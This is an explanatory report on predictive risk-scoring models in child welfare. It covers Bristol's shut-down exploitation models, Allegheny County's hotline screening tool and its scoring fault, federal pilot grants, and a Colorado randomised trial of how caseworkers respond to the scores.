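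Later figures were no easier to interpret. In 2021 the council told the campaign group Big Brother Watch that the sexual exploitation model was flagging around 450 children with a precision of about 80%, meaning that about 80% of its flags were right. Hurfurt calculated from these figures, in *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is...*, that the model might have flagged about 90 children wrongly. That estimate depends on how the council defined a correct flag. If it meant a child who already had an exploitation worker, the true number could be higher or lower. A government blog post, Supporting Families' *Reducing youth crime and exploitation in Bristol* (2021), said testing had confirmed "high reliability" for another Bristol product, launched in November 2019 to find young people whose friends might draw them into harmful activity.

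IICSA was more careful. It noted that Bristol's own analysis in September 2020 rated the model "Very Strong" both at avoiding false alarms and at finding exploited children. But it also cited a study of predictive models in four other areas by What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre. Those models missed four in five of the children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. IICSA concluded that agencies should use predictions as a supplement at most.

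Even a correct flag could be of little use. Davies recalls that most of the children with the highest scores already had social workers. "Most of the output told you what you already knew," he told Wilding and Burgess. One of the team's stated aims was to help caseworkers who had not considered exploitation, and the scores might still have done that. But a correct flag counts the same towards precision whether or not the caseworker already suspected exploitation.

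### From the model to the caseworker

At first the team emailed the scores to caseworkers in weekly spreadsheets. Staff disliked logging in to another system, and some passed around old copies. The team then moved the scores into the database, where a caseworker who looked up a child saw the final score and a short written summary of the child's risk indicators. The summary was an advantage over Wisconsin, where counsellors could not see which facts had gone into a score. The database also showed other scores, such as the risk that a child who had run away once would do so again. By December 2020 it had 600 users, who made about 5,000 searches a month.

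From summer 2018, analysts attached to Operation Topaz, the police unit for child sexual exploitation, had a fuller technical version. According to IICSA, they also received an automated weekly list of children at heightened risk. Topaz compared the list with its own information and drew up a "victim list", which it took to a meeting with other agencies every four weeks. In June 2020 the police identified more than 1,000 children across the force area as at heightened risk, far more than a meeting could discuss one by one.

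The team also used the scores to rank schools by their pupils' vulnerability, including exploitation risk, and the council used the ranking to decide how much social care support each school should get. This resembles the school-level targeting that researchers proposed for Wisconsin, although Bristol had to score every child individually to do it.

It is much less clear what training people had. On its page *Data science*, Avon and Somerset Police say that officers and other users get "a level of training" that depends on the product and how widely the force uses it. For a force-wide tool, the police also provide information on how the model works. Some users therefore got some training, but the page does not show what they learned or whether council staff who saw the exploitation scores got any. The council says it trains all safeguarding professionals who use the Children and Families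 View, a newer screen that displays records from the database, but learning to read a family's records would not in itself teach them how often a score is wrong.

The instructions also lacked detail. The council tells residents that the scores "support and inform professional judgement" and that a trained professional always makes the decision. This establishes who is responsible, but leaves a social worker to decide alone what to check first, how high a score must be before she acts on it, and what to record if she disagrees with it.

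### How the scores lost their users

In 2023 the non-profit Social Finance reviewed the database for Bristol and for neighbouring Somerset, which was planning something similar. It was favourable about the shared records, which saved staff time and could lead to "timelier responses", but called the risk scores the "weakest element" of the project.

Staff told the reviewers that the scores had become inaccurate, and the review found a cause in the data the model used. The police wanted to score children across all five council areas they cover, but could not get the other councils to agree to share data, so they stopped using Bristol's council data and ran the model on police records alone. Those records showed which children had committed a crime or been a victim of one, but not which had stopped going to school or had a mental health problem.

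People who knew the children noticed that the new results were odd. One staff member wrote in an email that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower than burglars. Others could not find children they expected to see on the list. One had worked through 30 names, emailing colleagues and checking details, but "kind of stopped doing that" because it took so long. Another felt uncomfortable using the scores without knowing where the numbers came from.

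The reporters quote from the review but don't say how many people it interviewed, so the quotations can't show how many staff felt this way. But at least some caseworkers checked the scores against what they knew and were right to distrust them. They could see that something was wrong without knowing the error rate. A new social worker who did not know the children could not have checked the scores this way.

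### The shutdown and the missing paperwork

The council shut down both exploitation models in May 2023, according to its answer to a freedom of information request. The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding* (2026) reported that answer in January. Consistent with this, Wilding and Burgess write that use had ended "by June 2023". The Cable describes the closure as quiet, and the reporters could find no public announcement from the council.

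The only recorded reason for the shutdown is that the models were "not fit for operational use". The Cable reported in January that the council reached this conclusion after an independent review. Wilding and Burgess attribute the phrase to council staff and say the Social Finance review ended around the same time as the shutdown, so the review may have prompted the decision or only confirmed it. Replies to records requests suggest that neither the council nor the police have any document explaining why they stopped.

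Social Finance had wanted to test the models itself but could not, because it could not find the source code or the lists of variables for either. Rob Procter, a professor of social informatics who advised on the review, said the developers had not documented their work "in anything like sufficient detail". The award application describes the sexual exploitation model as it was in 2019, before the police dropped the council's data, so it does not document the later version.

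Others have had trouble getting information from the council. In October 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on disputes over public records, decided that the council could withhold some material about the database on commercial grounds and probably held nothing else the requester had asked for (ICO, *Bristol City Council*, 2024).

### What Eticas reviewed

The investigation's starkest figures come from Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, and are easy to attribute to the wrong models. The police gave the reporters more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models dated to between 2017 and 2024, including models that predicted who would go missing, behave antisocially, or commit or suffer a crime. Wilding and Burgess do not list the two child exploitation models among the 13. The Eticas review is evidence about how the force built and monitored models generally,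 and it gives no error rate for the exploitation scores.

Eticas found that most of the 13 models had low precision, meaning a high share of their flags were false alarms. For more than three years, over nine in ten flags from a model for predicting burglars were wrong. The police replied that they had never deployed it, and that an automated audit had kept producing figures from a file nobody deleted. If so, no officer acted on those flags. It is still strange that the force had years of figures for a model it did not use when reviewers could not find the code for two models that social workers used.

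Eticas also found that the performance of some models changed sharply over time, which it called not typical of well-governed systems. The police had checked for bias by comparing the average scores of white people and people of colour, and found no significant difference. Eticas objected that this does not test whether a model discriminates. Two groups can have the same average score while one has far more false alarms or misses.

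Avon and Somerset Police still scores children. *Predictive Data Science Models* (2025), the force's list of models in use on 1 June 2025, includes no exploitation model, but it does include one that estimates which children will be repeat victims of violence and another that estimates which children will commit violence again. In the force's own tests, 27% of the child reoffending model's flags were false alarms, and the model missed 62% of the children who did reoffend. Its accuracy was 97%, which is misleading without the other two figures.

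Some of the other results look too good. The police report that their model for violent reoffending by adults identifies over 99% of those who reoffend and that fewer than 2% of its flags are wrong, while their general reoffending model identifies only 34%. Violence is hard to predict, so an officer might reasonably ask whether the police tested the violence model on the same cases they trained it on. The force says that an ethics group reviews every data science project, but a spokesperson told the reporters that the group had never met because there had been no potential ethical issue with any model.

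### What schools can see

The council opened the Think Family Education app to schools in January 2023, after a pilot in four of them. The app shows designated safeguarding leads (the staff in charge of child protection) and pastoral teams some of the database's information on their own pupils. They can see whether a pupil has a child protection plan, is in care or has gone missing, and whether there have been suspensions or crime incidents. By September that year 107 schools were using it, according to Vines Booth (2023), in *Calls to shut down ‘digital policing’ app in Bristol schools*.

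The criminal justice charity Fair Trials drew wide attention to the app that month. It reported that the system automatically alerts safeguarding leads to police reports about pupils and police contact with their families. It also described "predictive" alerts about pupils at risk of criminality. The charity later took its article down after a complaint from Davies, but part of it survives in SACPA's *Secret police system in Bristol schools monitoring and profiling children and families* (2023). On its own page, the council describes automatic emails about crimes, missing children and domestic abuse as a service for its caseworkers, and does not mention predictive alerts to schools.

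The app mostly shows records, but it has also shown schools the results of models. The Bristol Cable reported in June 2026 that safeguarding leads could view the exploitation scores. If the dates are right, most schools could have seen them only from January to May 2023. The council's current description of the app mentions no risk scores, but it includes pupils "at risk of NEET", a category that presumably comes from the model still in use.

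A police statement from September 2023, four months after the shutdown, complicates this. An assistant chief constable told Vines Booth that the database and app "provide a vulnerability-based risk score", and that it took account of whether a young person had been a victim of crime or gone missing. Those are risk factors for exploitation rather than unemployment. The public documents do not show whether he was describing a score that no longer existed or a different one that still existed.

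Schools must sign Bristol City Council's *Think Family Education Service User Charter* (2023) before they use the app. They agree to limit access to safeguarding and pastoral staff with suitable training, and accept that the data cannot give a complete picture of a pupil's life or justify a punishment such as exclusion. These terms are clearer than anything the council published for its own staff about the exploitation scores.

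Safeguarding leads at one secondary school told Fair Trials that they kept the app secret from parents and carers, and admitted that many would be concerned if they knew. One school is weak evidence of what more than a hundred others do. Campaigners linked the secrecy to the charter, under which schools are to share data on a "limited need to know basis", but that rule concerns pupils' information and does not stop a school from telling parents that the app exists. The council pointed out that it describes the app on its website, but few parents who have never heard of the app are likely to look there.

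In The Bristol Cable's *Police and council defend safeguarding app after calls to stop collecting info*, the council's main defence is that schools would receive the same information anyway "where there is a safeguarding concern or a child in need", and the app gets it to them sooner. The police make a similar argument and add that the database has helped protect hundreds of young people since 2015. Speed matters when a child may be in danger, and Social Finance's findings on the shared records support this part of the case. But schools previously received the information only after a concern had arisen. With the app, a teacher may start to worry about a pupil because of a reported police visit to the pupil's home. The defence also doesn't cover scores, because schools would not otherwise have received a model's estimate.

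### A child wrongly flagged and a child missed

Procter asked people to consider the effect on a family of "even one false positive" for criminal or sexual exploitation. That effect depends heavily on what officials think the label means. A child at risk of criminal exploitation is a potential victim, but the signs of that risk include intelligence about drugs and contact with offenders, which an officer can read as evidence of guilt.

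A case that the Cable reported in January shows how this might happen, although no one has linked it to a score. In March 2025 a man punched a 14-year-old boy outside his school in east Bristol, and the boy had a seizure. His mother, whom the Cable calls Naila, says the police referred him to social services as a suspected gang recruit while the investigation of the attack came to nothing. When she asked where the suspicion came from, the council replied that her son would have to send written consent from his school email account. What she eventually received did not show how he appeared in the database. The exploitation models had been off for almost two years by March 2025, so they cannot have scored him that month. But she had no way to find out whether the referral was based on an old score, a newer police model or an officer's opinion.

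Children whom the scores miss are even harder to find afterwards. One staff member told Social Finance that the team knew of young girls whom criminals were exploiting, but "we don't talk about them cause they don't fit". This suggests how a list can do harm even when staff have little faith in it. If they use meetings to work through the names on the list, other children can go undiscussed. Amy Newcombe, who coordinates a Bristol project for exploited young people, similarly told the Cable that a young person with "good" data may be struggling while the meetings are about somebody else.

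Davies thinks the scores did little harm because caseworkers ignored them. "They didn't understand it and they didn't value it," he said. But in 2019, when his former team was seeking an award, it wrote that the scores had "played a key role" in directing support to families. It credited the model, along with the rest of the database, with 243 cases going to key workers in 2017–18. Debbie Watson, a professor of child and family welfare who has studied the project since 2022, believes that the scores seriously affected some young people. Without a record of who saw which score and what they did next, nobody can check any of these claims, and the council cannot find the children it might owe a correction or belated help.

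Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, called the findings "deeply concerning" in June 2026. She worried that staff had used tools they neither fully understood nor trusted, and that this may have compromised their judgement. She asked for national standards and independent oversight. *Predictive policing*, by the campaign group Liberty, the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates, cites the Bristol case as a reason for new legislation and a regulator with real powers. The police said they were looking for an independent party to review their models. In February, the Ministry of Justice had announced that it would use machine learning to identify children for early help, with methods that the Cable considers strikingly similar to Bristol's.

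Christine Townsend, who chairs the council's committee for children, said the present administration uses no predictive analytics except the NEET model, and that analytics had "never replaced professional human judgement". She would not answer the Cable's questions about how the two exploitation models might have affected the children they scored.

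## Allegheny County: a family risk score at the child abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, kept much better records than Bristol of what staff did with risk scores. Its child abuse hotline has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016, and the county records the score for each call, the decision and the worker who made it. The county shared these records with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. A technical fault had produced some incorrect scores, so the researchers could see what workers did in those cases.

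### From the call to the decision

Allegheny's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A worker listens to the caller and enters the details. She can also look up every child and adult in the case on a system that combines records of child welfare, crime, public benefits and behavioural health. When she submits the details, the tool returns a score. She then recommends an investigation, a preliminary visit to find out whether an investigation is needed, or no further action. The whole process, including the report to a supervisor, takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to Cheng and Chouldechova's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022).

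The records contain hundreds of items, too many for a worker to weigh systematically in half an hour, so the county wanted the score to do this for her. The county intended it to help most when the caller's account was vague or incomplete. Workers could look up the same records before the county had the tool, so the score gave them a summary rather than new facts.

On many calls the score cannot change the outcome. Workers must send allegations of abuse, such as bodily injury, for investigation, and they make no decision about families already under investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) excluded both kinds of call, which left about two thirds of the scored calls. Most of these would have concerned suspected neglect, such as a child with nobody to look after them.

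### How the tool arrived at a score

The developers trained two models on calls the county had received between April 2010 and July 2014. One estimated the probability that the county would remove a child from home, and the other estimated the probability that somebody would call the hotline about the child again. The tool ranked cases by each probability and divided them into 20 equal groups, scored from 1 to 20. A score of 20 meant that a child was in the riskiest 5%, but not that removal was likely. Nor was a child who scored 20 necessarily twice as likely to be removed as one who scored 10.

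The worker saw only one score for the whole family, the highest any child received from either model. If a child scored 15 for another call and 17 for removal, and the other children scored lower, the screen showed 17. If the caller was worried about a baby but the score was a teenage brother's, the worker could not tell from the number.

A removal score of 18 or more also put a "mandatory screen-in" flag on the case. Despite the name, the worker could still close the case if a supervisor agreed. The flag depended only on the removal score, so a family's displayed score could be 19 because another call was likely, yet the case would have no flag if the removal score was below 18.

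In its first months, the tool gave no score if the database held nothing on the children. The county fixed this in December 2016. The rule about supervisors applied throughout the period that Cheng and Chouldechova studied, which ended in December 2019. *Better Together?* (2025), a study of a similar tool elsewhere, describes Allegheny's tool as predicting only removal within two years of a call, so the county seems to have dropped the forecast of further calls at some point.

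### The case against the records

Both outcomes were proxies for harm that depended on other people's decisions, such as a neighbour or teacher deciding to call again or officials deciding to remove a child. If people report some families more readily than others, a model trained on those reports will rate those families as riskier. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that makes this argument about Allegheny. According to that research, families in the system already live under too much surveillance, and the tool absorbs the biases of earlier decisions about them.

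The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that analyses data on abuses by governments, have audited the tool. It has also faced a federal inquiry over disability. Disability is a concern because of the tool's inputs. A parent who had psychiatric treatment through a public programme may have a record that the tool can use, while a parent who paid for a private therapist may have none. The first parent could therefore get a higher score without being more dangerous to a child. Even if the tool predicted removals accurately, this unfairness could remain, because the officials who decided on past removals may have held the same treatment against the parent.

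In the county's defence, it prepared more than most agencies. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that two outside researchers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, analysed the ethics of the system before its launch, and that an independent evaluation followed. Many agencies also believe that data can improve decisions about children's safety, and some families and child welfare workers see considerable benefit in certain proposed uses. The county's other defence is that a worker makes the decision and the score only advises them. Whether that protects families depends on how workers treat the score, which the hotline's records can show.

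### Whether workers used the score

The researchers first had to establish that the tool affected workers' decisions, because workers who ignored it could not be misled by it. The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, did this most fully in a longer paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which covers 12,680 calls from the 19 months before the tool's launch and 10,946 from the 17 months after it.

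Researchers calculated the scores that the tool would have given to calls made before its launch. Among calls that the tool flagged, or would have flagged, the share that workers sent for investigation rose from 65% before the launch to 77% afterwards. For all other calls, it fell from 61% to 49%. The 2020 paper gives lower figures overall but a similar rise for flagged calls, from 58% to 71%. Workers' decisions had not moved closer to the scores between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the change.

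The county also seems to have chosen its investigations a little better. After the launch, the share that ended with services for the family rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that led the county to reopen an earlier case rose from 11% to 16%. Two in three investigations still ended with neither, so those families went through a home visit and questioning for no recorded benefit.

It is less clear which part of the tool changed workers' decisions. In the main statistical model, each extra point on the score made about as much difference to decisions after the launch as before. But workers investigated more of the calls that should have been flagged and fewer of the others. This pattern fits the rule about supervisors, except that the fault kept the flag from appearing on many of those calls, and workers investigated them just as often. Most of these calls still showed fairly high scores,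 which may have been enough to prompt an investigation. The researchers also suggest that having the tool led workers to pay more attention to a family's history in general.

### The wrong scores

Until February 2019, some database queries that fed the tool returned zero when the true figure was higher. Suppose a mother had been the subject of four earlier reports. The tool might count none of them and give the family a score of 12 instead of 17. The worker would not know the score was wrong, but she would see all four reports if she opened the mother's file.

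The county later recalculated the scores with the right inputs, so the researchers had both the score the worker saw and the correct score for each call. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high. The researchers praise the county for disclosing the fault, since such faults are common and agencies seldom admit to them.

This gave the researchers a natural experiment, in which events outside their control create roughly the conditions an experimenter would have set up on purpose. No ethics committee would let someone show hotline workers false scores for real children. The researchers could compare families with the same displayed score, some of whom had been scored correctly and some of whom should have had a higher score. Workers who simply followed the displayed score would investigate both groups equally often.

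Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, hotline workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting the investigated families, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Acceptance is another official's decision and does not prove that a child was in danger, but it suggests that the hotline workers had good reasons for their choices.

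The pattern held for the most serious cases. Workers investigated families who should have been flagged at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They also investigated around 30% of the families with the lowest displayed scores.

The comparison can prove only so much, though, because the fault was not random. For example, only a family with earlier reports could have four of them recorded as zero. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from a family's data how wrong its score would be. Among families who should have had the same score, the odds of being investigated were about 1.7 times as high for those whose score was too low as for those whose score was correct. If workers had only corrected for the error, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. The families with low scores were probably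 in more trouble than the correct score indicated, and workers could tell this from the call or the file.

The study shows that workers kept reading the records and listening to the caller, and that a wrong score did not stop them from acting on what they learned. It does not show that they can sense when a computer has made a mistake. The finding is reassuring about errors that the file can reveal, but much less so when the records themselves are wrong, because the worker and the tool would then be relying on the same bad information.

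### Flags that should not have been there

Workers did less well when the tool overstated the risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers treated families with inflated scores differently from families with correct scores, except at the top of the scale, where they were less likely to investigate families with inflated scores.

Flagged cases are a harder test of workers' judgment because closing one requires a supervisor's approval. Workers and supervisors closed about a third of flagged cases, so they did not treat the flag as an order. In the 2020 paper, workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, which the researchers took as evidence that workers recognized the mistakes.

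The longer paper more usefully compares families flagged by mistake with similar families who had no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the mistakenly flagged families. Their investigations also seem to have led less often to services or a reopened case. Both results are consistent with automation bias, but only 41 calls had a mistaken flag, and neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance.

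The result is still plausible. A worker who wanted to close a flagged case had to persuade her supervisor, and if she was wrong, both of them had gone against the tool. She did not have to persuade her supervisor to send an investigator to the house. A rule that makes one mistake harder to commit will tend to produce more of the opposite mistake, which in this case was an unnecessary investigation that burdened the family.

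### Black families and poor neighbourhoods

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon found that workers disagreed with the tool about one time in three. Fogliato and colleagues examined how workers' judgement affected the gaps between groups of families. They calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of families but picked those with the highest displayed scores.

| Share of calls investigated | Before the tool | Workers with the tool | Highest scores only |
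|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The tool alone would have produced a racial gap of 15 percentage points. When workers made the decisions, the gap was 9 points, the same as before the county introduced the tool. The gap between poorer and other neighbourhoods would have been 11 points with the tool alone, but was 1 point when workers decided. However, the researchers' statistical models do not show that introducing the tool narrowed this gap.

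*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* summarises another Carnegie Mellon study that reached the same conclusion, that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. The summary points out the irony that the county had wanted the tool to correct workers' subjective judgements. The county can fairly reply that the tool never made decisions about families on its own. But this defends the workers' judgement more than the score, and it would no longer be true if workers began to defer to the score.

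Workers apparently did not deliberately override the score more often for one race. They responded to a rise in the score in much the same way whether or not a Black child was involved. The gap narrowed because they also considered other information, such as what the caller had said. Discounting the scores of Black families to help them would be a different practice, which these results do not support.

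A gap of 9 points may still be unfair. In the longer paper's model, the odds of an investigation were about one and a half times as high for families with a Black child, at every level of risk and both before and after the launch. Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for more features of each case, including the ages and number of the children, and found that these features explained the gap. The fault was part of the explanation, because it had affected the scores of Black and White families differently. Both analyses start with calls to the hotline, so neither can show bias in whom people choose to report.

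### Experienced and newer workers

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought three circumstances had probably helped workers resist wrong scores. First, workers could always open the original records and had time to do so. Second, many had taken calls for years without a score and knew how to read a file. Third, the tool showed the score without reasons. Reasons might have exposed the fault, since a worker would have noticed "earlier reports: 0" beside a family she knew. But they might equally have convinced her that she didn't need to open the file.

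The second circumstance was worrying because every year a hotline loses some of the workers who learned the job without a tool. To test whether it mattered, Cheng and Chouldechova compared senior workers, who had handled at least 300 calls before the launch and at least 300 after it, with junior workers, who had started after the launch and had also handled at least 300.

Senior workers were far more likely to send a family for investigation, even when the score and the other facts of the case were the same. Junior workers' decisions followed the score more closely. A family's chance of an investigation therefore depended partly on which worker took the call, the kind of inconsistency the county had bought the tool to reduce. The study does not establish which group was right. Closer agreement with the score could mean that junior workers were more consistent or that they relied on it too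 much.

The researchers found no evidence that junior workers made more mistakes than senior ones when the score was wrong, as would be expected if they relied on it too much. Workers in general were more likely to investigate when the score was too low, and experience made no detectable difference. This is encouraging, although junior workers in those years still had senior colleagues to learn from. Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies to find ways to preserve what experienced staff know before they leave.

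Before the launch, the county gave all its call workers and the main administrators a three-hour training session on what a predictive model is, how the developers had built this one and how well it predicted. That was more training than many school staff in Wisconsin got. But workers hired later missed the session, and their decisions followed the score most closely. Training could not have warned workers about the fault, because nobody at the hotline knew of it. Workers protected families by routinely reading the original records, which they had at hand.

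### Other states and the 2026 federal grants

Despite the attention Allegheny's tool has received, few other child welfare agencies have adopted one. An ACLU survey in 2021 found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. Illinois and Oregon each stopped using a tool, while Los Angeles County expanded one. When the news site StateScoop reported on a federal meeting about such tools, it still listed Oregon among the adopters, along with Colorado, Los Angeles County and New York City. Only four of the 21 state and local agencies at that meeting came from states where counties used such a tool.

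The federal agency that funds state child welfare programmes, the Administration for Children and Families, wants wider use of predictive models and gives its reasons in a brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). Most American agencies assess risk with questionnaires that staff fill in by hand. According to the brief, these take a long time and predict poorly, while a model can use records the agency already holds and give more consistent results. It also says that trials and other studies indicate that models could improve children's safety and reduce disparities. Allegheny's records support only part of this, since investigations there led to services slightly more often after the launch but the racial gap stayed the same.

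In May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families offered $6 million for pilots in a notice to applicants, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026). It planned ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000, each for a three-year project. Only state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies could apply, and scoring hotline calls was among the uses the government most wanted to see. The notice requires each agency to keep checking its model after launch and to explain how it will recalibrate the model, whether its risk thresholds suit the local population and when staff may override them. Continuous checks might have caught Allegheny's fault sooner, but only if somebody had compared the inputs the tool received with the original files.

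The government has since made the awards. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), a federal notice from August, lists the winners as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets about $600,000, or $200,000 a year, to cover all costs, including the model, its monitoring and an evaluation. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reported that the government had received 21 applications and expected the projects to begin on 30 September. Some winners will score hotline calls, and others will use models for tasks such as choosing foster homes. Alex Adams, the official in charge, told StateScoop that all of the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making".

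The government has been less exact about training the people whose decisions the models will support. The Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), the press release that launched the scheme, says the money will help agencies train staff in responsible use, and StateScoop reported that the grants require such training. The project requirements in the notice are vaguer. Applicants must describe their "training infrastructure", support their workforce in using the models alongside professional judgement, and take part in federally organised training for grant holders. Reviewers also give credit for experience of training child welfare agencies. But neither the project requirements nor the scoring criteria say that a hotline worker must have any training before she sees her first score, or what that training should cover.

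## Field studies of caseworkers who are shown a score

Allegheny's records show that hotline workers changed their decisions after the county introduced its tool, but they don't show whether children became safer. A Colorado county tested this by randomly choosing which families' scores its workers could see. *Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports that children whose scores were visible went on to have fewer injuries, although workers were no more likely than before to investigate children with high scores.

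### A randomised trial in Colorado

In this county, hotline workers pass most reports to a team of about five social workers, which meets the next weekday morning. The team hears the caller's account, looks up the family's history and decides whether to send an investigator. It sends one for about 30% of reports. About 170 workers sat on these teams during the 17-month trial, which began in November 2020.

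The trial randomised households rather than teams, so the same team might see scores for one family and "no score" for the next. A household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

Like Allegheny's tool, this one gave scores from 1 to 20. The score reflected the chance that the county would place a child in foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a child who scored 1, 14% for a child who scored 15, and 48% for a child who scored 20. The tool did not use race, ethnicity or disability. It also did not use the new allegation, so the score mainly summarized the family's earlier contact with child protection, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves.

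Before the trial, workers received training that used examples to explain why they should not decide on the score alone. State law requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. The law does not allow an investigation of a high-scoring child's case if the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

In the meeting, someone, usually the supervisor, looked up the score after the team heard the caller's account and before it discussed what to do. Workers did not have to check the score, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

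### Fewer injuries, with some uncertainty

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records. They chose in advance six kinds of hospital visit that earlier research had associated with maltreatment, and counted those visits starting 30 days after the report.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the tool | Estimated change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
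| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 543 | -13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | -21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | -12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | -44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | -34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 12 | -16% | 0.585 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. All six estimates point to less harm, but none has a p-value below 0.05, the threshold researchers usually use. The published figures are compatible with anything from a fall in injuries of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

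The main result is that an index of harm combining the six kinds of visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care during the trial and those who did not. The researchers had not chosen a formula for the index in advance, which left them some freedom to pick a favourable one. They tried several other formulas and got similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10.

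*Better Together?* also lowered its estimate of the fall in injuries, from 29% in the January 2025 version to 21% in the February 2026 version. The tool probably did reduce harm, but an agency should not count on injuries falling by a fifth.

For 11% of the children who should have had a score, workers tried to look it up but the system was temporarily unavailable. These children fared about the same as those in the group without scores, which supports the result.

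### How decisions improved

Seeing a risk score did not lead the Colorado teams to investigate more of the high-scoring children. They investigated children at about the same rate whatever the score, with or without the tool, and the total number of investigations did not change. An earlier draft reported that the decisions of workers with the tool matched the scores slightly less. The researchers withdrew this finding because it came from including 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool.

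With the tool, the teams chose different children to investigate at a given score. They still turned away some children with the highest score, 20, but later harm among those children was only 0.1 standard deviations above average, compared with almost 0.6 without the tool. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the tool, compared with 6% when it did not. The investigators themselves did not have the tool, so the difference probably reflects the teams' choices.

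The researchers' explanation is that a score predicts how likely a bad outcome is, while a team has to judge what another visit would achieve. Two children might both score 20, for example. An investigator visited the first child in March about the state of the flat, and the new report repeats that complaint. Nobody had reported the second child for three years, but a new partner moved in last month and a teacher has seen bruises. A visit would probably achieve more for the second child. In the trial, the county had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

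The score may have helped by summarising the history, which saved the team some work and let them concentrate on what was new. When the tool was available, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the reduction in harm was in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

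These are small changes in wording, and the researchers cannot rule out that the score mattered less than the reminder to consider the family's history. The trial did not test a cheaper reminder, such as a form with a question about what had changed since the last report.

### Racial and other gaps

Without the tool, hospital records showed more harm to Hispanic children, girls and children in low-income families than to other children. The gaps were about 50–80% smaller with the tool, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the groups combined, but it was caused by a software error.

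Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. A low score may have prompted teams to ask why a family worried them more than other families did. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23, so the true change could be far smaller.

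The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. It would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did, with no sign that this would have protected them better. In Allegheny, too, following the scores alone would have led to wider gaps than the workers' decisions did.

### What caseworkers said in their meetings

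Hospital records show what happened after a decision but not how the team reached it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which had a similar tool. The teams discussed 207 reports, for about 12 minutes each on average, and could see scores for a randomly assigned share.

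Workers largely ignored scores in the middle of the scale. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. "I don't know what that means." The screen showed the percentage of children at each score who later went into foster care, but the teams never discussed it. They could have learned from it that a score in the middle of the scale did not mean an even chance of placement. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance, and even those who scored 20 had only a 35% chance.

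Very high and very low scores got more attention. When a score agreed with the team's view, workers welcomed it and moved on, and the researchers never heard anyone question such a score. When it disagreed, workers looked for reasons the tool was wrong. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the county had already investigated them. In another case, workers thought the score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight, and did not account for the step-parent who now lived with the child.

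These were good reasons to depart from a score, but other explanations were guesses. Some workers thought a parent's criminal record raised the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. Questioning only the scores they disliked was also risky. A family that has just moved from another state may have a low score because its records are elsewhere, and a team that already wants to close the case has little reason to check.

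The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times by leading workers to look again at evidence they already had. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker returned to the child's cuts, which might have been scratches, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with this, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case.

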